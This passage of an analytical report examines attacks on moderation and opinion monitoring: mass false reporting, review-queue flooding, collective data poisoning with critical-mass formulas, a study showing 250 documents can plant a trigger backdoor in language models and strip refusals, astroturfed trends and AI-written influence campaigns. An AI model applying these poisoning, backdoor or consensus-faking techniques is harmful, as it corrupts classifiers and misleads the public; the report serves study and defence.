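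The number of reports is not among the three factors that Meta names, so a large number should not by itself get a post removed. But each report gives the software or a reviewer another chance to make a mistake, especially if the reports allege different violations.

The best-documented case comes from Vietnam. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) described a network that falsely reported activists and other critics of the Vietnamese government to get them removed from Facebook. Its members used mostly real and duplicate accounts, and sent hundreds, sometimes thousands, of complaints about their targets. These figures don't measure how often the complaints succeeded. Many members also ran fake accounts that posed as the targets and then reported the real accounts as fake, according to a passage from Meta's full report reproduced by Hack Liberty. Radio Free Asia's *Facebook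 removes accounts targeting critics of Vietnam's government* reported that the Vietnamese government said the accounts Meta removed belonged to "anti-state" elements.

Under the policy Gleicher announced, Meta removes networks that work together to get an account or post wrongly taken down. According to BusinessWorld, it had already removed E47, a separate Vietnamese group whose members reported posts they disliked. ITPro's *Meta clamps down on South Asian cyber espionage operations involving Facebook* mentions another mass-reporting network, in Indonesia.

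Attackers can also use copyright complaints to get harmless posts removed. In August 2026, the campaign group Repro Uncensored said it had confirmed dozens of removals, restrictions and disabled accounts among people documenting protests in Albania. Its *Coordinated Digital Attacks Target Activists Documenting Albania’s Flamingo Revolution* says most cases appeared to involve coordinated copyright reports. Some accounts received several notices within minutes, and one person who filed reports admitted being paid $1,800 in cryptocurrency to take down multiple accounts. The group says platforms acted before establishing whether the claims were legitimate. This evidence comes from an organisation that campaigns against such removals, and it doesn't identify who paid.

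### What 20,000 false flags do to a review queue

Suppose classifiers and users flag 5,000 posts a day, and reviewers can check 6,000. One day an attacker adds 20,000 false flags on different posts. If reviewers choose at random, the share of the queue they see is:

6,000 / (5,000 + 20,000) = 24%

Reviewers see about 1,200 of the 5,000 ordinary flags and leave 3,800 unchecked. If the platform keeps everything in the queue, 19,000 posts remain at the end of the day. Reviewers can normally check only 1,000 more posts a day than arrive, so they need 19 more days to clear the backlog from a single day's attack.

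Who is harmed depends on how the platform treats posts awaiting review. If they remain fully visible, abusive posts stay up longer. If the platform hides them or ranks them lower, as Halevy and colleagues described, each false flag harms its target before anyone has read the post. The operator could shorten the queue by raising the classifier's threshold, but this drops the lowest-scoring posts first. If the attacker's posts have high scores, the operator mostly stops checking borderline posts from everyone else.

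An attacker who wants to fill the review queue has to spread the flags across many posts. If the 20,000 flags were reports about only 40 posts, a platform that groups reports by post would have 5,040 items to review, well within its capacity. So a campaign to silence a few people won't necessarily overload the reviewers.

The false flags also have to look plausible. In *Collective Obfuscation and Crowdsourcing*, Laufer and Grupen (2022) studied 5,164 call logs from 2017 for VOICE, a US hotline for reports of crimes linked to immigration. Opponents had flooded it with UFO stories, music and silence. The junk calls were longer than the real ones, but a quick look at their topics was enough to identify many of them. Laufer and Grupen warned that language models could help future campaigns write reports that resemble real ones.

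**Ranking by severity.** Suppose 500 of the 5,000 ordinary flags concern severe harm, such as threats of violence, and the attacker's 20,000 flags concern minor offences. Reviewers who start with the severe cases see all 500, compared with about 120 if they choose at random. They then have time for 5,500 of the other 24,500 posts, including about 1,010 of the remaining ordinary ones.

The attacker can respond by making the false flags look severe. Anyone filing a report can allege a serious offence, and Shi and colleagues' images received a chosen label about four times out of five. If all 20,000 false flags enter the severe group, reviewers spend the whole day there and see only about 146 of the 500 truly severe posts. They see none of the other 4,500, so ranking by severity works much worse than choosing posts at random. Ranking by how likely a post is to break the rules would push down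 false reports about plainly harmless posts, unless the attacker can also fool the classifier that estimates this likelihood.

A platform could instead give priority to people whose earlier reports were mostly right. Suppose 3,000 of the ordinary flags come from reporters with good records and 2,000 from people with no record, and all the attacker's accounts are new. Reviewers see the 3,000 first and then about 273 of the other 2,000. This disadvantages first-time reporters, who may be reporting because someone has just started to harass them.

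To get around this, an attacker can first give accounts a good record by using them to report posts that really do break the rules, including posts the attacker has put up for the purpose. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts, mass-produced in Pakistan and probably stored for later use. Meta did not link them to false reporting. Such accounts could pass a check on account age but would still need a history of accurate reports.

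| Order of review | False flags | Ordinary flags seen, out of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any | 1,200 |
| By severity | Look minor | 1,510 |
| By severity | Look severe | 146 |
| By reporter's record | From new accounts | 3,273 |
| By reporter's record | From accounts with good records | 783 |

Building good records takes work, and an account should lose its good record once reviewers reject its reports. But in the last case, reviewers reach only about 5,200 of the 20,000 false reports that day. If each report came from a different account, nearly 15,000 accounts would still have good records the next morning.

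## Changing what the classifier learns from its users

Users can also change the classifier itself. Companies train classifiers on texts that people post, so anyone who posts may be adding to the training data. Poisoning means changing that data so that the classifier learns something the attacker wants. In one experiment, altering fewer than 125 of 25,000 texts was enough to do this. But the group that altered the texts also chose their labels, which users of a real platform often can't do.

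### Where the labels come from

Users write the texts that a classifier learns from, but someone else may label them. A group's influence over the classifier depends largely on who labels the texts.

| Who supplies the label | Example | What a group can do |
|---|---|---|
| The author | Stars on a customer review | Choose the label |
| Other users | Reports that a post breaks the rules | File false reports |
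| Moderators | Decisions to remove, keep or restore a post | Mislead or recruit a moderator |
| Paid annotators | Labels that trained staff assign under a written policy | Change only the text |

Suppose a review site retrains its sentiment classifier every month, using star ratings as labels. In January, a group of customers adds the same slogan to their reviews and gives one star. The February version learns to link the slogan with unhappy customers. In March, it labels a friendly review as negative because the review contains the slogan. Planted posts can shift totals without retraining, but retraining on them makes the error continue after the group stops posting.

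### How large the group must be

In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) worked out how many people must coordinate changes to their own data to influence a model. They call this practice algorithmic collective action. They had in mind groups such as gig workers, whose income depends on a platform's rankings, and they don't regard the practice as inherently hostile. Technically, it closely resembles a poisoning attack.

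In the review example, the slogan is the signal and "negative" is the target label. Hardt and colleagues proved that the group's success rate S is at least:

S ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × K × ξ,  where  K = ((1 − ε)Δ + ε) / (1 − 2ε)

K is only shorthand for the longer expression, and S and ε have different meanings here than in the formula for rewording posts.

- **S** is the share of ordinary reviews that the trained classifier would label negative if someone added the signal to them.
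- **α** is the group's share of the training data.
- **ξ** is the share of ordinary reviews that already contain the signal, or an upper limit on that share.
- **Δ** shows how strongly ordinary data points to a different label. For each text with the signal, take the probability of its most likely label and subtract the probability of the target label. Δ is the largest of these differences.
- **ε** shows how far the classifier is from the best possible one, which always picks the most likely label for each text. The classifier's choices would be the best possible if the label probabilities differed from the true ones by at most ε. The best classifier has an ε of 0, and the bound requires a value below 0.5.

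The critical mass is the smallest α that achieves a chosen success rate, S*. Rearranging the bound shows that the critical mass is at most:

α* = Kξ / (1 − S* + Kξ)

Suppose the group wants a success rate of 90%, and the training data has a million reviews labelled positive or negative. Among ordinary reviews, even the friendliest wording has a 10% chance of a negative label, so Δ is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If ε is 0.05, then K is (0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05) / 0.9 = 0.9. The table compares a new slogan with a common word.

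| Signal | ξ | Critical mass, at most | Reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new slogan | 0.01% | 0.00009 / 0.10009 = 0.09% | About 900 |
| The word "delivery" | 5% | 0.045 / 0.145 = 31% | About 310,000 |

The group's 900 reviews with the slogan outnumber the ordinary ones that contain it by about nine to one (900 to 100), and the ratio is the same for "delivery" (310,000 to about 34,500). A smaller majority may be enough in practice, but the bound has to cover the worst case, in which the ordinary reviews all resemble the same tenth of the group's reviews and outnumber that tenth.

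A less accurate classifier is harder to influence. If ε is 0.2, K rises to 1.4, and the group needs about 1,400 reviews for the slogan and 410,000 for "delivery".

The rare signal requires only a small group, but it affects only texts that contain it. That suits someone who wants to hide abusive posts, because they can add the signal to each one. It is of little use to someone who wants to shift a total, because they can simply write critical reviews instead. To change how the classifier classifies other people's reviews, the group needs a word that other people use, and the critical mass for such a word is enormous. A new product's name may be an exception. Few reviews mention it before the launch, so a rival could link it with negative reviews by posting only a few, and many customers would use the name afterwards.

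### A test on résumés

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on nearly 30,000 résumés from a platform for freelancers. They trained a small variant of BERT to assign each résumé up to ten IT skills, and repeated the training more than 2,000 times, varying the size of the group. The group's members inserted an unusual character into their résumés and changed the label to a chosen skill. The researchers then inserted the character into all the test résumés and counted how often the model predicted that skill.

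The group consistently controlled the prediction with well under 0.5% of the training data, or fewer than 125 of 25,000 résumés. The spacing of the character made little difference. Longer training made the attack more successful, as the theory predicts when a classifier gets closer to the best possible one.

### What a group can calculate in advance

A real group can't use Hardt and colleagues' bound directly, because it doesn't know how often the signal appears in other people's data or which labels go with it. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) replaces these unknowns with estimates that members can make by pooling their unaltered data. The group also needs the total number of users, which platforms often publish, and must assume a value for ε.

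The new bound subtracts an allowance for sampling error, which shrinks as the group grows. When a group of k people estimates a share, the allowance is √(ln(1/δ) / 2k), where δ is the accepted risk of a larger error. At a risk of 0.1%, this comes to 1.9 percentage points for 10,000 people and 0.6 points for 100,000. A group that makes up 5% of a platform's users can therefore predict its success more reliably when the platform is larger.

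The researchers simulated a platform with a million car ratings, on which a group of users tried to make the classifier label certain SUVs "Poor". The bound was about 10% of users, but just under 5% were enough in the simulation. About 3% were enough when the group only wanted to stop the classifier from predicting "Excellent", whatever label replaced it. Both shares are much larger than in the résumé test, probably because other users also rated those SUVs, whereas only the group used the special character.

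The calculation assumes that members' original data resembles everyone else's. Gauthier and colleagues point out that people who campaign against SUVs probably have less data about SUVs than the average user, which would make their estimates less reliable.

### When members make mistakes

Members of a large group may misunderstand their instructions. *Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) calls the resulting deviations coordination noise and tests their effect on the same résumé task. Some members inserted the wrong character or put the right one in the wrong places, and in some tests they also chose labels at random.

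For a group that made up 0.5% of the data, high noise in both characters and labels cut its success from nearly 100% to just under 60%. When members made mistakes only in the text and still chose the right label, its success fell only slightly.

A group half as large did better if it made fewer mistakes. In a training set of 20,000 résumés, a group of 0.25% has 50 members, of whom 45 follow the instructions if the noise is 10%. A group of 0.5% has 100 members, of whom 60 follow them if the noise is 40%. More members of the larger group followed the instructions, so the other 40 must have reduced its success, probably by teaching the classifier that résumés with unusual characters could have any label.

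Free riding is another problem for volunteers. In a simple model by Hardt and colleagues, joining costs each member c, and people who stay out still receive a share γ of the benefit S that each member gets. A person gains by joining only if S is greater than c / (1 − γ). If full success is worth £100 to each member, joining costs £10 and outsiders receive 80% of the benefit, another person gains by joining only if the group's success rate is already above 50%.

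One operator with 100 fake accounts can use a program to make the same change in every post, and doesn't have to persuade anyone to join. The theory therefore describes a centrally run campaign better than a volunteer one, although it was written with workers and consumers in mind.

### When several groups act at once

Opposing campaigns may plant the same signal with different labels. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan et al., 2025) reports that adding a second group made the first up to 75% less effective. It also reports that two groups with different target labels can hurt each other even when they use different characters as signals, perhaps because the classifier treats the characters as similar.

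Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, extended the bound to any number of groups. It subtracts a further penalty for competition, which for the best possible classifier is:

overlap × (combined size of groups with other targets / size of this group)

Overlap is the share of another group's posts that contain this group's signal, taken from the group where that share is highest. Suppose supporters and opponents of a new road each make up 1% of the data, and 30% of the opponents' posts contain the supporters' slogan. The supporters' guaranteed success then falls by 30 percentage points. If there are three times as many opponents, it falls by 90 points. Groups with the same target label do not add to this penalty, so allies do not need to merge or agree on a signal.

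To use this formula, a group has to know what its rivals are doing. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) combines the formula with Gauthier and colleagues' approach, so that each group can calculate a bound from its own data and partial knowledge of the others. A group that knows nothing about the others has to assume the worst case. The researchers checked that the bounds held for classifiers trained on artificial data and US census data.

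### Training that limits each person's influence

Some companies train models with differential privacy, a method that limits how much any one person's data can affect the result. At each training step, the program caps the change that a single example can cause and adds random noise. This protects personal information and also weakens a signal that an attacker has planted in the training data.

Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2026), in *Crowding Out the Noise*, tested this on résumés, two collections of images and a bank's marketing records. Stronger privacy raised the critical mass on all four but also made the models less accurate. The researchers concluded that a firm can't rely on privacy to stop a sizeable group without making its model uncompetitive.

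The guarantee covers individuals and weakens quickly for groups. At a common privacy setting of 1, one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of up to about e, or 2.7. For ten people who act together, the limit is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which is too high to offer much protection. The experiments show that the added noise can still make a group's attack harder, but the formal guarantee doesn't cover this.

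Other safeguards can help the group. A poster by the same team, *Algorithmic Collective Action Directed at Fair and Private Learning Algorithms*, reports that a method for making models fairer lowered the critical mass. The method focuses on the part of the population the model serves worst, which makes the model more sensitive to small groups.

### Why 250 documents can be enough

In the theory, a group's size is its share of the data, which suggests that a larger training set offers more protection. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found otherwise for language models. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added documents in which a trigger phrase came before gibberish, so that a model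 would learn to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

The attack worked on models of every size with 250 of these documents, although the largest model trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. The documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. The attack failed with 100 documents.

This roughly fits Hardt and colleagues' bound. If no ordinary text contains the trigger, ξ is 0, and the bound guarantees full success for a group of any size. In practice, a model needs a minimum number of examples to learn the link, and that number seems to depend little on how much other text it is trained on.

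The result does not mean that 250 posts can corrupt a moderation classifier, because the models produced text instead of labels and the attackers wrote both the trigger and the response. The résumé group had similar control over both text and label. The researchers also didn't test whether the effect survives the later training that turns a language model into a usable product. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a similar attack.

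The researchers also gave finished models, including Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, extra training on examples of requests and replies. The poisoned examples taught the models to drop their usual refusals when a trigger appeared. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Developers train language models as classifiers in a similar way, using labelled examples, so a large collection of honest labels may not protect those classifiers either.

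Souly and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Wan and colleagues in which 100 poisoned examples made a language model treat chosen words and phrases as negative. This would directly threaten opinion monitoring if an attacker could get such examples into the training data. The easiest way to do that may be to infiltrate the outside contractors from whom companies often collect this kind of data, but Souly and colleagues note that few studies have examined how practical that is.

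### When someone else chooses the labels

All the small numbers above are for attackers who controlled the labels. If paid annotators read each post and label it correctly, a group can change only its own texts. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that changing labels may be impossible, and Battiloro and colleagues give the example of a city whose staff fill in the label field and lock it.

The group can still put its signal into texts that will receive the target label anyway. Someone who wants to get insults past a moderation classifier could add the signal to many harmless posts. Annotators would rightly label these acceptable, and the classifier might learn to associate the signal with acceptable posts. The attacker would then add the signal to the insults.

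This takes far more posts. In the résumé test, members who already had the target skill inserted the character and left their labels unchanged. The model began to predict that skill reliably only when about 10% of the résumés with that label contained the character, which was between 1% and 5% of the training set. Even then, the group couldn't reliably make it the model's top prediction. A moderation classifier that must choose between "violating" and "acceptable" gives only a top prediction, so the attack might fail there altogether.

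The theory points the same way. If members can't change labels, the critical mass is at most:

α* = (1 − (1 − ε)p)ξ / ((1 − S*)((1 − ε)p − ε) + εξ)

Here p is the lowest probability that the target label has for any text in the ordinary data. In the review example, p is 0.1, and the limit for the slogan rises from about 900 people to about 20,000. The larger figure includes members whose reviews are positive, who change nothing. For "delivery", the formula gives more than 100%, so it guarantees nothing. It also guarantees nothing if p is below about 5%, and annotators would accept a blatant threat much less often than that. Borderline posts are therefore easier to get past the classifier than blatant ones.

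Careless labelling helps the attacker. Hardt and colleagues found that replacing even a small share of the training labels with random ones greatly improved the text-only group's control over the top prediction. Random labels raise p because every kind of text then sometimes receives the target label. Platforms that pay for careful annotation get some protection against poisoning as well as a more accurate classifier.

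The attacker's posts also have to reach the annotators. Suppose a platform picks 5,000 of 10 million posts at random for labelling. An attacker who wrote 1,000 of the 10 million can expect 0.5 to be chosen. But a platform may prefer to label posts that users have reported, since a random sample contains few violations. If the attacker reports all 1,000 posts and the platform picks its 5,000 at random from a total of 20,000 reported posts, about 250 of the attacker's posts will be in the training set, or 5% of it.

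False reports could do more damage if the platform used them as training labels without checking them. A group could then report its opponents' posts and teach the classifier to flag their slogans. If moderators check the reports first, the group gains only when a moderator makes a mistake or is on its side.

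## Campaigns that flood the data with planted posts

Flooding means submitting enough planted posts to change the totals or exhaust the reviewers. A campaign can do this without corrupting a classifier's training data or getting the classifier to misread anything. Campaigns have flooded lists of popular topics and arguments about companies, and may have flooded government consultations. There is often good evidence that a count was wrong, but much weaker evidence that the wrong count changed a decision.

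### Fake trends in Turkey

Twitter (now X) shows users a list of "trends", topics that have suddenly become popular. In the late 2010s, agencies in Turkey sold places on this list. In *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks*, Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues (2019) worked out how the agencies did this. "Astroturfing" means faking grassroots support, and these attacks were ephemeral because the posts disappeared within minutes.

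One operator controlled many accounts. At about the same moment, each account posted a single tweet containing the client's keyword and a few random dictionary words, and deleted it a few minutes later. Twitter updated its trends every five minutes but did not check whether the tweets it had counted still existed, so the keyword trended anyway. People who clicked on it usually found no trace of the attack, and the operator could fill the empty page with new posts.

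Many of the accounts belonged to real people who had given away their passwords, for example to a scheme that promised free followers. The quick deletions hid the tweets from the owners too. The researchers signed up a test account for one such scheme, and the account posted 563 tweets in six months.

To measure the scale, Elmas and colleagues used an archive of 1% of all tweets, which also recorded when users deleted them. They counted a trend as attacked if it met two conditions. The archive had to hold at least four deleted tweets about it made of random words, which corresponds to about 400 on all of Twitter, and users had to have deleted more than 45% of the random-word tweets about it. On trends that people had already checked by hand, this rule produced no false positives and missed about 1% of the attacks.

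The researchers found 19,485 fake trends from between June 2015 and September 2019, and 108,682 accounts that took part in the attacks. The table shows the average daily share of trends that came from these attacks in the summer of 2019.

| List | Share from attacks |
|---|---|
| Turkey, top 5 | 47.5% |
| Turkey, top 10 | 26.7% |
| World, top 5 | 13.7% |
| World, top 10 | 19.7% |

Four days before the rerun of Istanbul's mayoral election in June 2019, the share of Turkey's top five reached 68.4%.

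The attacks created most of these trends rather than just boosting topics that people were already discussing. In 70.6% of the 1,650 attacks with exact times, the operators had deleted all their tweets before the keyword trended. Attacked keywords typically reached the trending list in about five minutes, compared with 63 minutes for other trends. The researchers estimated that 94.8% of attacks with hashtags succeeded, but that figure is probably too high because their rule for detecting attacks would miss small ones that failed.

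Journalists and researchers who used the list to see what the public cared about saw topics that almost nobody had been discussing. An advertisement for a café attracted only the operator's own accounts, but popular users took up a slogan for an Istanbul election candidate, and a hashtag that meant "Syrians get out!" started a real public argument. By then, a count of genuine tweets alone would also have shown a popular topic.

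Elmas and colleagues reported the attacks to Twitter in July 2019 and again in June 2020. According to a later version of their paper, the attacks were still going on in February 2021.

### 20,000 emails to an air-quality agency

In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District voted 7 to 5 against new rules on gas heaters. The agency regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. The rules would have charged manufacturers a fee for each gas furnace or water heater and set rising sales targets for electric ones. Before the vote, the agency received more than 20,000 comments against the rules. Most items on its agenda get fewer than ten comments.

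The comments came through CiviClick, a company in Washington, D.C., that sells software for advocacy campaigns. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, identified Matt Klink as the consultant behind the campaign. Klink is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the local gas utility. He did not answer questions about who had paid.

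Nobody has established how many of the comments were planted. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted over half a million people in the region from its database. If so, real people could have sent all 20,000 messages even if only about 4% of those contacted responded.

According to Takemura, in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, the agency tried to check the comments by contacting 172 people whose names appeared on them. Five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a comment, and three knew nothing about the comments submitted under their names.

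The three-out-of-five result comes from a tiny sample. Even if the five people had been chosen at random, the true share who knew nothing about their comments could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They also weren't a random sample, because people who discover a letter in their name that they never wrote may be more likely to reply. The agency said it could not draw a definitive conclusion.

Staff also found several messages that came from the same CiviClick address but carried different people's names. That could be a sign of fraud, or it could be how the software delivers letters for real people. Another message thanked the agency's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that the agency itself had drafted.

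The Los Angeles Times first suggested that CiviClick had used AI in the campaign. Clevinger later denied this to the newspaper and to Takemura, but confirmed that the company offers clients AI tools to personalise messages. For anyone trying to measure opinion, whether the named sender consented to a letter matters more than who or what wrote it. A letter drafted by a language model expresses a resident's real opinion if the resident approves it, but a letter sent under a stranger's name does not express that stranger's opinion, even if a person wrote it.

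The effect on the vote is also uncertain. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. In a sponsored article, Klink called the platform the deciding factor, but a consultant has a commercial reason to say a campaign worked. Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments*, by a writer who watched the meeting, reports that many board members mentioned concerned citizens when they explained their votes.

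Those members had also heard from citizens in other ways. About 250 people joined the meeting in person or online. Klink said that almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups had opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court. Two changed votes would have reversed the result, so the emails could have decided it even if their effect was small. But no one has been able to separate their effect from that of everything else.

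Cases from elsewhere provide clearer evidence that campaigns sometimes use people's names without their knowledge. Takemura describes two county commissioners in North Carolina who answered emails supporting a gas pipeline, part of another CiviClick campaign, and learned that the supposed senders had not written them. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people denied sending comments that a campaign on a different platform, Speak4, had submitted in their names. These cases do not show how common the practice is.

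Environmental groups asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate the heater campaign. Neither had opened a formal investigation when Takemura's article appeared in 2026.

### One number on a government form

Commenters on Regulations.gov, the website where US federal agencies collect comments on proposed rules, could inflate a rule's comment count without writing extra comments. The form had a field where people who attached a file could enter how many people or organisations their comment represented. The field accepted any number up to 999,999, and the website added that number to the total it displayed for the rule.

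Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe testing this on a proposal from the Bureau of Land Management. By the next day, the count had risen from 310 to over a million. The General Services Administration, which runs the website, removed the question on 4 September 2026 but did not correct the old totals. The table compares the number of comments the website lists as received with the number agencies have posted publicly.

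| Proposed rule | Received | Posted |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Land Management (the test) | 1,037,743 | 4,477 |
| Federal grants | 496,606 | 164,654 |
| Maintenance of one Airbus model | 656,575 | 4 |
| Paying copyright royalties online | 91,510 | 0 |
| Protected waters | 121,798 | 2,095 |

Reporters cited the figure of about 500,000 comments on the grants rule as a sign of public interest. That was about three times the number of comments posted, roughly 164,000, which would still have been a very large response.

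The two numbers can differ without any cheating, because agencies may still be reviewing comments or may choose not to post some of them. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) posts one letter to represent thousands of identical ones, which probably explains most of the gap for its proposed rule on protected waters. Marcum and Haddad also checked a random sample of 300 proposed rules, and for most of them the numbers matched closely. The gap for the Airbus rule is much harder to explain, because technical orders of this kind usually attract only a handful of comments. The researchers could not prove that anyone had inflated the count, but they couldn't think of another cause.

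The test shows that one person could add a million to a total, but nobody knows how many people did. It changed only the number at the top of the page, so a reporter who quoted that number would have been off by a million. If an agency had run the comments through a tool like Consult, which labels each response by theme, the test would have added at most one response to any theme.

### The backlash against Cracker Barrel

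Companies that monitor opinion often track how many posts mention them, and that number can rise quickly for reasons that have little to do with customers. On 19 August 2025, the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel announced a plainer logo. Angry posts followed, and within about two weeks the company had restored the old logo and removed pages about diversity and LGBTQ people from its website.

The analytics firm PeakMetrics checked whether the posts on X came from automated accounts. Gizmodo's *Cracker Barrel Outrage Was Almost Certainly Driven by Bots, Researchers Say* reports the firm's figures for two periods. The last two columns give the approximate numbers of posts that the percentages represent.

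| Period | Posts | Flagged as likely bots | Flagged posts | Other posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours (sample) | 52,000 | 44.5% | 23,000 | 29,000 |
| 19 August to 5 September | 2,020,000 | 24% | 485,000 | 1,535,000 |

The first percentage is more striking, but the second covers the whole period in which the company changed its mind. PeakMetrics also found that people posted the earliest complaints and bots then amplified them. These findings suggest that the bots made a real backlash look bigger than it was.

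They may also have changed the volume of posts much more than the mix of views. About 1,000 of the 52,000 early posts called for a boycott, and PeakMetrics flagged 49% of those. Boycott calls made up about 1.9% of the full sample and would have made up about 1.8% with all flagged posts removed. Including the flagged posts would therefore have almost doubled a company's count of boycott calls but barely changed their share.

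All of this depends on how accurately PeakMetrics identifies bots. A detector that wrongly flagged one in ten human posts would report 10% bots in a conversation that had none. An account that behaves like a bot may also belong to a real customer who uses reposting software. PeakMetrics did not link the automated accounts to any organisation or government, so the case is good evidence of suspicious activity but only weak evidence of a planned campaign. PeakMetrics's data also doesn't show what Cracker Barrel's executives saw or how much weight they gave it.

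### 200 accounts out of 200,000

A network's size can also be a misleading measure of its effect on a particular debate. In August 2026, X announced that it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 accounts with suspected links to China. Only about 200 accounts, or 0.1%, had posted about data centres in the United States, according to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*. Those accounts argued that data centres raise household electricity bills and strain the power grid, and some posted cartoons of operators getting rich while consumers paid.

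X gave the number of accounts but not how many posts they had made or how many people had seen them. It also did not say what the other accounts were doing or why it suspected a link to China. If each of the 200 accounts had posted ten times a day, they would have added 2,000 posts a day. That would be about 1% of a national debate with 200,000 daily posts, but it could outnumber the genuine posts in a discussion about one town's planning application.

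Other evidence makes the suspicion of a Chinese campaign more plausible. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that the company had banned. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) adds that operators asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms, and used invented American and Chinese immigrant identities to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. This is evidence that the operators tried to join the debate, but it doesn't show that they changed anyone's view of data centres.

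X itself described the debate over data centres as legitimate, and many Americans worry about their electricity bills regardless of any Chinese campaign. Exposing a small campaign can therefore mislead people into thinking that real opposition is fake. According to TechRadar, Republicans called on the FBI to investigate opposition to data centres as a Chinese psychological operation, even though Republicans led 55% of that opposition. An official who dismissed all the critics as bots would misjudge public opinion far more than one who counted 200 fake accounts as real.

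### Comments written with ChatGPT

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two more campaigns, one from Iran and one from Russia. The Iranian operators used ChatGPT for mass commenting on social media. According to i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026), the comments accused the United States of aggression, cast doubt on Israel's reliability as an ally and presented Iran as a victim standing up to pressure. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that the same operators invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names.

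OpenAI is well placed to know what its users ask ChatGPT to write, so its account is strong evidence that the operators produced comments in bulk, but much weaker evidence that anyone read them. In an earlier case, which OpenAI called "High Five", operators wanted to fill the comment sections of Facebook posts. OpenAI judged that they had partly succeeded at best. Every comment it found had fewer than ten replies, likes or shares, and most had none. On TikTok, the comments clustered around five channels that the operation ran itself.

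Planted comments that nobody likes or answers still raise the total when a monitoring system counts every post about a topic. They would have much less effect on a system that weighted posts by how many people had seen them, as Pinterest does when it measures rule-breaking content.

The Russian operators in the October report instead ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI rated the campaign Category 5 on a scale of how far campaigns spread, the highest level it had yet disrupted. It put High Five, with its mass of comments, in Category 2. These two cases suggest, but can't establish, that a convincing institution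 can achieve more than a large number of comments.

### Whether any campaign fooled a classifier with its wording

No documented case among these campaigns involved wording posts so that a classifier would misread the opinion in them. Planted posts help a campaign only when the classifier labels them correctly, so the operators had no reason to use the rewording programs, look-alike letters or injected instructions described earlier, at least against the opinion classifier.

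They did have a reason to get past filters for spam and automated accounts, and the Turkish attacks come closest to an attempt to do so. Some of the random words in the tweets were so rare that a native speaker might need a dictionary, and Elmas and colleagues suggested that the operators chose them to get past Twitter's spam filter. The researchers were guessing from the tweets, since they had no access to the filter. Some of the failed attacks had phone numbers, swear words or terms related to pornography in the keyword, which is consistent with filtering. But random words may have been just an easy way to make each tweet different.

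Operators can also avoid detection by changing how their accounts behave, as in the Chinese plans that OpenAI found. This is different from altering a text so that a classifier mislabels it.

Personalised letters are harder to trace to a campaign. When the EPA groups thousands of identical letters under one representative copy, officials can see that they came from a campaign. If a language model rewrote each letter, software that looks for exact copies would not link them, and they might look like thousands of independent comments. CiviClick offers a tool that does this but denies having used it in California. The theme classifier would still label each rewritten letter correctly, but it would be a mistake to treat the letters as independent.

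*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) describes another kind of flood aimed at machines, in which the pro-Russian "Pravda" network publishes the same articles on hundreds of websites that few people visit. The websites are awkward to use, which suggests that they are meant mainly for the software that collects training data for language models. This resembles the poisoning described earlier, but it targets models that write text and relies on repetition instead of adversarial wording.

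Unit 42 reported injected text meant to get past an AI ad-review system, which shows that people try to fool classifiers outside the laboratory. No such case is known in opinion monitoring, but one could have gone undetected. An analyst who receives only totals would not notice a post that had slipped through a filter. In Turkey, most of the evidence disappeared within minutes, and researchers found it only because an archive had recorded the deletions.

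### Whether a fabricated consensus changes opinions

Planted posts could distort a measure of opinion, and they could also change the opinions themselves. Researchers disagree much more about the second effect.

Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI makes it possible to fabricate a consensus. They describe "swarms" of AI agents that keep the same identities over time, remember earlier conversations and work towards a shared goal. The agents vary what they write, whereas older bots often pasted the same message. A swarm could join many separate communities, adapt to the way members of each one talk and add likes to its own posts, so that people who normally disagree would appear to agree.

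Planted posts can influence people who treat other people's opinions as evidence. Suppose someone reads ten comments on a new road, seven in favour and three against. If a single operator wrote five of the supportive comments, the reader sees a clear majority in favour even though the real commenters oppose the road three to two. Readers who adjust their views to fit what others seem to think may then move towards the operator's position, and some will repeat it in their own posts.

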